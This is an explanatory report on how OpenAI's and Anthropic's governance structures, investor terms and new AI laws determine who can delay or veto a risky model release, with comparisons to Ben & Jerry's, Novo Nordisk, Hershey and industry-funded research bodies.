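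One advantage of overlapping membership is that people who sit on both boards will hear about the company's plans. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 complained that managers had withheld information from them. But people on both boards may also have to review decisions they helped to make. Fried argues that Altman himself selected the current board (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

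The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but it also has money at stake. During the Musk trial, OpenAI's lawyer valued the foundation's shares at about $200 billion. If a delayed release cut the company's value by 5%, those shares would lose about $10 billion, leaving the foundation less to spend on its charitable work.

Outside enforcement depends mainly on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms it accepted. OpenAI must also notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance. Neither office approves individual models, and the public cannot force the committee to use its veto. If the committee privately decided not to intervene, the attorneys general might never find out.

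The terms could change. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because it was lowering the price investors would pay at a listing. He was less worried about OpenAI dropping the word "safely" from its mission statement, since the foundation's duties and veto remain.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic divides power among three groups by giving each a special class of share. Its prospectus describes five classes in all.

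| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
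| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg names the four current trustees: Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty at the listing. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and can serve any number of one-year terms.

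*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. According to Zinner, it gained the right to elect four in February 2026.

For most of 2026, however, the trust did not have a majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he could have decided a split vote against the trust's directors during those months, provided he had no conflict of interest.

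Accounts disagree about how directly the trust can intervene. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that it can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a passage in the prospectus stating that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

The trust's advance-notice rights may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's pre-listing charter required it to notify the trust before certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This notice presumably gives the trust time to act through its directors.

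The founders control the general vote, which elects the other three directors. New shares cannot dilute their 50.1% of that vote, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their ordinary shares without losing it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. The special share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

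### Who can end the trust

Anthropic's trust has always had "failsafe" provisions. According to the 2023 account, they would allow a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust became more powerful. Fried and Reiter call these provisions a kill switch, because shareholders could use them to end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen.

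Outsiders could not check the details before the listing. loops found no such override in the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. That charter required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes to turn the trust's share into ordinary stock. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

The listing appears to have changed who can overrule the trust. Class A shareholders hold 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the founders, let alone assemble a supermajority. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic planned as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

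If Mowshowitz is right, an override that investors once held now belongs mainly to insiders. Those insiders also have money at stake. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, though all have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. The employees own shares too, and the *Harvard Law Review* article on "amoral drift" treats shareholding staff like them as the greatest concern.

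### One disputed release at each company

In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when the founders, the trust and the investors disagree. A hypothetical case helps answer this for both companies. Suppose a new model is ready, but the safety staff want two more months of tests because they think it might help someone make a biological weapon. The chief executive wants to launch next week because a rival has just released a similar model, and the largest investors agree.

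At OpenAI, the safety staff would take their concerns to the Safety and Security Committee, which could order the company to delay releasing the model whether or not it had crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds. The chief executive could not overrule the committee but could lobby the foundation's other directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board. Investors could not vote out any of the directors, though they could offer jobs to staff who wanted to leave or refuse to fund the next round.

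The committee has ample formal powers, so its weak point is its members' willingness to use them. The directors would remember how quickly the 2023 board lost a similar fight, and the members might decide that the evidence was too weak to justify another. If they did, outsiders would see only a normal launch.

At Anthropic, the trust could not stop the launch on its own. It could advise the board and, since April 2026, ask for an outside review of the company's risk report. To delay the release, the four directors it elects would have to outvote the other three. Those four would weigh shareholders' interests against the mission and would have no duty to ignore those interests. The release would go ahead if one of them voted with the other three, or if one of their seats were empty and the chief executive broke the tie in favor of the launch.

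The trust could then replace a director who had voted for the launch, but finding a successor would probably take longer than a week. If the founders wanted the release badly enough, they could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Investors would hardly need to act, because the founders would already be on their side.

If a chief executive wanted to delay a launch for safety and investors objected, both companies' structures would protect the chief executive fairly well. Anthropic's investors could not outvote its founders, and at OpenAI only the foundation could replace the directors. Protecting the public is harder when managers themselves want to rush a launch, and OpenAI's committee veto is the more direct tool for preventing that.

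### Fried and Reiter's case for an investor override

Critics of these arrangements usually expect the people in charge of the mission to do too little, because they have no financial reason to pursue it and face constant pressure from founders, funders and staff with shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that these people may also do too much. Because investors cannot replace them and nobody can measure how well they serve a goal as open-ended as the benefit of humanity, they may make a costly mistake that also harms the mission. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble".

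Their main example is the dispute between Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's over sales in Israel. Unilever controlled the ice cream maker's operations and finance, but the directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

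Several American states sold Unilever investments in response, and customers on both sides of the issue organised boycotts. According to Gioino, Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth in six months, which cut its market value by between $20 billion and $26 billion. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories it controls, although the directors had wanted to end those sales. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

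Fried and Reiter see the firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 as a second case of double trouble. They conclude that a company with guardians should give investors an override like Anthropic's. Fried told Gioino that the threat of removal restrains the guardians. They can still push the company towards its mission, he said, but will back down if investors strongly object.

Fried and Reiter's argument is mainly about what investors should accept and what companies are likely to adopt. They write that they do not know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors cannot remove. They also doubt that guardians at one or two developers can do much good, because rivals without guardians will rush to take any profitable opportunity the guarded companies give up. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

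### How well the three cases support the argument

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians can override investors for the sake of a mission that sharply conflicts with profit. Each case can be interpreted in more than one way.

Ben & Jerry's is the clearest failure, but the size of the loss is doubtful. Within days of the announcement about Israel, Unilever warned that rising costs would squeeze its profit margins. Its shares dropped again in January 2022 after it tried to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Both events fall within the six months Gioino uses to measure the loss, so the dispute cannot explain all of it. The paper discloses that Fried gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes it covers.

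The case could equally support the view that guardians have too little power. Unilever used its control of the operations to defeat the directors within a year. Their mistake was to start a public fight they lacked the power to win. The comparison with AI is also loose, because the directors could harm the parent company's reputation but had no product whose release might endanger the public.

A critic could also read OpenAI's crisis as a sign that the board was too weak, since the staff and Microsoft defeated it without any formal override. An investor override would have weakened the board further.

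Fried and Reiter think Anthropic may have avoided a public crisis because its guardians know that shareholders can remove them. But the trust gained the power to elect a majority of directors only in February 2026, and one of its seats became vacant in May, so there has been little for a shareholder override to prevent. Fried says the structure would need to work for 10 or 15 years before others might copy it.

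Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two examples of guardians whom investors could not remove. Both companies had a crisis, but two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, particularly since Ben & Jerry's arrangement had worked quietly for two decades before its crisis. The paper also notes that the companies Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI have no guardians. That suggests people who lived through OpenAI's crisis did not want to repeat it, though the two founders may not have wanted to share control anyway.

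### What an override gives back to investors

An investor override returns power to the people the firewall was meant to restrain. Fried and Reiter accept that the override makes guardians more likely to do too little. They think this tradeoff is worthwhile from an investor's point of view because an override also limits the damage that reckless guardians can do.

Investors lose money from a justified veto as well as a mistaken one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guardians block two releases, and each delay costs investors $20 billion. One model was safe, while the other would have caused an accident costing outsiders $100 billion and investors $5 billion. Investors would gain $20 billion by overriding the veto on the safe model and $15 billion by overriding the veto on the dangerous one. If they cared only about money, they would override both, and the accident would cost outsiders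 $100 billion.

An override can also work without being used, through the anticipation route described earlier, if guardians yield to shareholders as Fried expects. A high threshold would make this less likely, because guardians would need to worry only about decisions that nearly all shareholders opposed.

A company could limit reckless guardians without giving investors that power. OpenAI's arrangement offers one possible model, because the attorneys general own no shares in the company. A court or regulator could disregard the cost to shareholders and remove guardians only for acting dishonestly or ignoring their stated purpose. This would not protect investors from honest guardians' expensive mistakes, and investors might ask for a lower share price in return.

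So far, investors have not demanded much in return for giving up control. Lichtenberg cites data compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founders of the most promising companies can insist on special shares. Even so, the figures give a popular developer little reason to think it must offer investors an override to raise money.

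### A weak trust or powerful founders

Some of the trust's critics think it cannot resist shareholders at all. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum written before the listing, argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, on terms the company had not published. loops made a similar complaint about the unpublished trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might bind the trust to choose certain directors.

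Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers in global health, security, economics and physics partly support him. The trustees may be very good at judging whether managers are honest, but they would depend on others to judge whether a test for dangerous abilities was adequate. The trust did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, though the trustees may have agreed with the change.

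Other critics worry more about the founders. Popular AI warns that a small group's judgements on safety, access and acceptable uses could shape Claude for years, and that customers and shareholders can do little about them. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* argues that the founders' shares and the trust both concentrate long-term control at the top. Power over an important technology would then rest with seven founders and a handful of trustees who choose their own successors.

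Both complaints can be true, because they concern different threats. Since the listing, investors have had less formal power over Anthropic and the founders have had more. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei saying on the day of the listing that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. The founders' control protects Anthropic's safety commitments as long as all seven share that obsession. If they change their minds, the trust is the main check left, and the founders may be able to overrule it.

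The balance would shift again if most of the founders left. Their special share would lapse, ordinary shareholders would elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trustees serving then may matter more than any current trustee, and the current trustees will have chosen some of them.

### Companies that foundations already control

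Foundations have controlled large companies for decades without a crisis like OpenAI's. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark holds about three-quarters of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk, with little more than a quarter of the shares. The other shareholders have prospered under this arrangement for most of its history. A trust that supports a school for poor children controls the American chocolate company Hershey.

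Fried and Reiter argue that these companies avoid severe conflict because the foundations' missions and the investors' interests largely coincide. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's spending on research and charity depends on the company's success, and Hershey's profits support the school. Neither foundation has to ask its company to hold back a successful product. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia also have controlling owners with a mission, but according to Fried and Reiter they have no outside investors whose interests could conflict with it.

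In October 2025 the Danish foundation showed that such an owner can change a company's board within weeks. It wanted Novo Nordisk to respond faster to competition in weight-loss drugs, and the chair and six other directors left after they could not agree with it on how to change the board. But the foundation was pushing for commercial success, so investors had much less reason to resist than they would if OpenAI's foundation replaced the company's directors to delay a profitable model.

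Hershey offers a closer precedent for the attorneys general. In 2002 its trust tried to sell the company so that the school's money would not depend on a single business. The sale would have brought in billions, but the town feared losing jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, an elected official with no shares in the company, went to court. A judge temporarily blocked the sale, and the trust gave up. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could be in a similar position if OpenAI's foundation ever agreed to a deal that weakened its safety powers.

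## Limits on what an investor may own, see and veto

A developer can also restrain investors through the terms of their investment. This requires no trust or foundation, and the developer can set different terms for different investors. Most of these limits affect formal control or funding dependence, two of the four routes of influence described earlier.

| Limit | Route it mainly narrows | Known use by a developer |
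|---|---|---|
| Shares without votes | Formal control | Anthropic, for Amazon, Google and other suppliers |
| No board or observer seat | Formal control | OpenAI, for Microsoft since July 2024 |
| No consent right over releases or safety policy | Formal control | Common, since standard investor vetoes leave releases out |
| Barriers on technical information | Funding dependence and anticipation | OpenAI in part, which keeps code and weights of internal models from Microsoft |
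| A cap on one investor's share | Formal control | Anthropic, for Google and Amazon |
| Refusing certain investors | Selection | Anthropic, for Saudi buyers in 2024 |
| Payment up front | Funding dependence | Anthropic in part, at its listing |
| A cash reserve | Funding dependence | Anthropic |
| Publishing investors' rights | None directly | Anthropic, with redactions |

### Votes, seats and vetoes

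Withholding votes costs a sought-after company very little. When Anthropic went public, it also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four chip companies. These investors paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for voting shares (Anthropic, 2026). A less popular developer would probably have to offer a discount.

These buyers had other reasons to accept. Five of the seven already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, according to Zinner, and their contracts set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of the shares, had also agreed to take notes in place of rent. Rijo reports that notes issued during a breach of the agreement carry 13% interest instead of 9%. On a $1 billion note, Anthropic would owe an extra $40 million in the first year, which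 Broadcom could collect without a vote.

Keeping investors off the board removes their advice as well as their influence. In the study of airline routes, startups did better when their venture investors could visit more easily, so a young company may lose useful advice. Anthropic gave its cloud investors no votes, but a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital joined its board in 2023.

A developer gives up almost nothing by ruling out any investor veto over releases, because few investors ask for one. A developer might prefer to give an investor the right to delay a release but not to speed one up. The joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft described in 2023 worked roughly like this.

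### Information

An investor cannot react to a postponed release it never learns about, so limiting investors' access to technical information gives managers less reason to fear their reaction. These limits also reduce the practical help investors can give the developer, since a cloud company that hosts a model has to know something about it.

A developer could give a cloud company's engineers access but forbid them to share what they learn with the people who decide on investments. The FTC study suggests that several cloud companies treated their investments and cloud contracts as linked, which would make this rule hard to enforce. Outsiders would need a way to check compliance, as auditors do under foreign-investment mitigation agreements.

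### Caps and refusals

A cap on one investor's shares does little to reduce a developer's dependence if the same company also lends it money, sells it computing power and resells its product, as Google does with Anthropic. A cap on everything a developer gets from one company, including chips and sales, would reduce dependence more. But few suppliers can provide computing power on the scale a frontier developer needs, so a strict cap of this kind might slow the developer's growth.

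A developer can also select its investors by refusing some of them. It then gives up whatever their money would have bought, so the refusal lasts only as long as managers can do without that money. Anthropic lost no funding when it refused Saudi buyers for FTX's stake in the company, because the proceeds would have gone to FTX's creditors. A year later, when it wanted capital for itself, it sought Gulf investment.

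### When the money arrives

When investors pay up front, a developer no longer risks losing the money because a delay makes it miss a target. Anthropic's listing removed this risk for part of its funding. Google had promised up to $20 billion more if certain conditions were met, and the chip designer AMD had promised up to $5 billion as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. At the listing, Google paid immediately for $10 billion of shares and AMD for $2.5 billion. Zinner points out that these purchases reduced the conditional money by the same $12.5 billion, so Anthropic gained certainty but no extra funds.

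Amazon's $35 billion conditional investment in OpenAI is harder to interpret. According to GeekWire, the money would have lapsed if the two companies' collaboration agreement had ended, and Amazon redacted from its filing the milestone that could force it to pay. Amazon could also pay early. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon had paid everything by the end of July 2026, although OpenAI had not gone public. Either OpenAI met the redacted milestone or Amazon chose to pay early.

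Investors sensibly pay in stages so that they can stop funding managers who waste money. If they must pay everything at once, they bear the risk of waste and will want a lower share price or closer supervision.

A cash reserve protects a developer against pressure from any funder, current or future. After fees, Anthropic raised about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, on top of the $131 billion it already had. It owes $70.7 billion in contractual bills in the year from the end of September, which averages about $12 billion every two months, or 5% of the cash. Anthropic could pay its suppliers through a two-month halt in all sales, though it would also have to cover salaries and other costs.

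To build a reserve, existing owners must sell more of the company than it needs to sell today. Managers also don't have to keep the money. Anthropic plans to spend the proceeds on general purposes that include computing, and new chip orders could use up the reserve within a few years. A developer could set aside a fund that managers may spend only during a safety delay, but none is known to have done so.

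### Publishing the terms

Publishing investment agreements lets staff, customers and regulators see which powers investors have, and makes unusual demands harder to hide, but it doesn't reduce those powers. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its first public registration statement, including its investors' rights agreement and its financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Rijo found that Anthropic had redacted the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity figures tied to Amazon's. Outsiders can see that a target exists, but not whether a two-month delay would make Anthropic miss it.

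*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each developer publish a "governance map" naming who can stop a training run or a release, and who can overrule that person. A developer could add its investors' rights to the map without waiting for a stock-market listing. The main drawback is that this would weaken its bargaining position, because each new investor would ask for the best terms that anyone else had received.

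### Two research bodies that industry paid for

Research sponsors have tried many of these limits for longer than AI developers have. The Health Effects Institute in the United States and the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World each took large sums from an industry whose products cause harm, and each described itself as independent. Scientists and officials came to rely on the institute but largely shunned the foundation.

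The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle companies set up the institute in 1980 to end a dispute. A 1977 change to the Clean Air Act had made the companies test the health effects of their emissions, and each side was producing science to defend its own position, as the institute's then president explains in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022). The EPA and 24 vehicle and engine makers shared the cost, according to an early government audit, GAO's *Air Quality Standards*.

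Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 and promised it $80 million a year for 12 years. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) examined more than 700 items and found that the funding agreement required research on "tobacco harm reduction", a field that includes the heated tobacco products Philip Morris was selling as an alternative to cigarettes.

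| | Health Effects Institute | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The EPA and vehicle makers together | Philip Morris International alone |
| Who chose the board | The EPA's head and the industry sponsors had to agree on it | The foundation's president, who appointed directors on $50,000 a year |
| Who chose the studies | A committee that the board appointed without asking sponsors | The foundation, within the field its funding agreement set |
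| Publication | Every result, with a separate committee's commentary | Often on its own or its grantees' websites, or as papers without prior peer review |
| Policy | No positions | Some of its papers argued against tobacco controls |

The institute's sponsors did have influence, since they helped to set its priorities and renewed its funding every five years. It depended on them about as much as a startup depends on its next funding round. But the sponsors, the EPA and vehicle makers, wanted different answers, so if either had pressed for a convenient result, the other would have had good reason to expose it.

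The arrangement held up when industry, the EPA and Congress all called for an independent check of two large studies that had linked fine-particle pollution to deaths. The institute's team got access to all the data and in 2000 largely confirmed the findings, even though vehicle makers had good reason to dislike them.

The foundation was independent mostly on paper, and the wording of its agreement later changed. The 2018 agreement described it as "free from influence" by Philip Morris. Legg and colleagues found that a 2020 version said "free from improper influence" and expressly allowed the foundation and the company to exchange information. By then, according to *Heated tobacco products*, the heads of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada had refused to work with the foundation. *Public health round-up* reports that the World Health Organization also refused.

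In September 2023 Philip Morris ended the agreement and paid a final $122.5 million, roughly three and a half years of funding. The foundation no longer had to please a funder to get its next payment, and its new chief executive told Asian Trader that any doubts about its independence "can be laid to rest". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2024) disagreed, because Philip Morris had created the foundation and had been its only source of money. The final payment could not undo the selection of staff, topics and researchers over the previous six years.

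Two cases are too few to isolate a cause, especially since the tobacco industry's history would have damaged any organization it funded and the account of the institute's safeguards comes from the man who ran it. Even so, the comparison suggests that having funders with opposing interests matters more than a contractual promise of independence.

This bears on who should pay the outside experts who test AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards that include disclosing auditors' financial ties, stopping companies from shopping for friendly auditors, and finding ways to pay auditors that do not rely on the company under review. Rosenbacke and colleagues want all developers to pay into one fund run by an independent body.

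A common fund would stop any one developer from cutting off an evaluator that criticized it, but it would not add a funder with an opposing interest. American cigarette makers jointly funded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which mostly studied pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A fund more like the Health Effects Institute would need a government, or insurers who pay for accidents, to contribute a large share and help choose the board.

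### A term sheet without votes

A term sheet is a short document that sets out the main conditions of an investment before lawyers write the full contract. In an invented example, a cloud company offers a developer $12 billion on six conditions.

| Clause | Effect on the investor's influence |
|---|---|
| 1. The investor receives shares without votes | Removes its vote |
| 2. It gets no director and no observer | Removes its voice on the board |
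| 3. The developer needs no consent for releases or safety policy | Removes any veto over them |
| 4. It receives monthly accounts but no technical information | Hides the tests, but not a fall in sales |
| 5. It pays $4 billion now and $8 billion if revenue reaches a target by 31 December | Makes $8 billion depend on fast sales |
| 6. The developer rents computing from it, and it may cut the capacity at three months' notice | Lets it threaten the developer's daily operations |

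The developer now wants two more months of tests before a release. As in the earlier example, its managers value the extra safety at $900 million and expect to lose $400 million in sales. They think the delay makes them 15 percentage points more likely to miss the revenue target and so lose the $8 billion. They estimate that this would cost the company $4 billion after it replaced some of the money, so the expected loss is $600 million. They also see a 4-point risk that the annoyed investor will cut capacity worth $5 billion to them, which adds $200 million to the expected loss.

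Keeping the promise would cost a total of $1.2 billion, so the managers drop the tests. None of that cost comes from clauses 1 to 3. If the investor had votes and a board seat, it could also try to outvote the managers, but it doesn't need to.

If only clause 5 changed, so that the investor paid the $8 billion on a fixed date, the cost would fall to $600 million and the managers would finish the tests. Changing only clause 6 would leave the cost at $1 billion, which is still too high. The investor could also keep its target and agree to extend the deadline by the length of any safety delay. It would worry that managers would blame poor sales on safety, so an outside evaluator might have to confirm the reason for each delay.

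### Legal duties that bind every developer

Three laws now cover many of the same subjects as frontier safety frameworks. Investors can negotiate over contracts, but their objections do not exempt a developer from any of these laws.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
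| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, a large developer whose investor wants shorter tests must either follow its published framework or revise it and publish the reason. The law also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so giving a false technical reason for a commercial decision could also break the law. If the investor wants less published, the developer may withhold trade secrets and security details, but not results that are merely awkward. The law also bars retaliation against safety staff who report violations.

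New York's law is similar to California's and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's disclosure-based approach.

The European rules go further because a company cannot weaken them by editing its own policy, and the European Commission can restrict a model's sale. But the law does not set how many weeks a test must last, so a developer under pressure can still argue that a shorter test was enough.

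The fines differ greatly in how far they could offset a funder's pressure. In the earlier example of a developer with three months of cash, keeping the promise cost $500 million more than managers thought it was worth. California's $1 million fine would be too small to change their decision. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the $500 million if managers saw more than a one-in-three chance of paying it. Under any of the laws, publicity and lawsuits would add to the cost of a violation.

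Unlike a private limit on investors, a legal duty also lowers R, the revenue lost through delay, because rivals have to meet it too. But commitments that the laws don't cover, such as promises to pause, still depend on the developer's own terms with its investors.

### The case against strict limits

Limits on investors can make it more expensive for a developer to raise money. Suppose they lead investors to pay 5% less for shares in a developer that would otherwise be worth $1 trillion. To raise $20 billion, the developer would have to sell about 2.1% of itself instead of 2%, which would cost the existing owners roughly $1 billion. That is more than the managers in the example thought one safety delay was worth, though the same limits might protect many later decisions.

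There is little sign that Anthropic had to accept a lower valuation in exchange for these limits. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that its public benefit status could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount. Yet the shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, 7% above the offer price. Developers with weaker sales would have to give up more, so strict limits are easiest for companies whose investors already have the least leverage. A new developer that tried to copy them might fail to raise enough money to compete.

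Investors also watch managers, which may be one reason injuries fell at listed companies after private equity firms bought them. An investor who fears a lawsuit may ask about a skipped test before anyone else does. So a rule that keeps technical information from investors should still let them see incident reports and failed safety test results.

Anthropic's public shareholders have less protection of this kind than most. The company describes itself in its registration statement as a "controlled company", a status that allows exemptions from Nasdaq requirements such as having a majority of independent directors.

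Votes that investors give up usually go to somebody else, and at Anthropic they went mostly to insiders. Besides the founders' special share, Rijo describes two permanent proxies that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares belonging to two charities. Employees lose their special voting shares if they leave for a rival. These arrangements make it hard for a funder to force a dangerous release, and equally hard for a worried shareholder to stop one that the founders want. The Californian and European duties apply whether the funders or the founders are pressing for the release.
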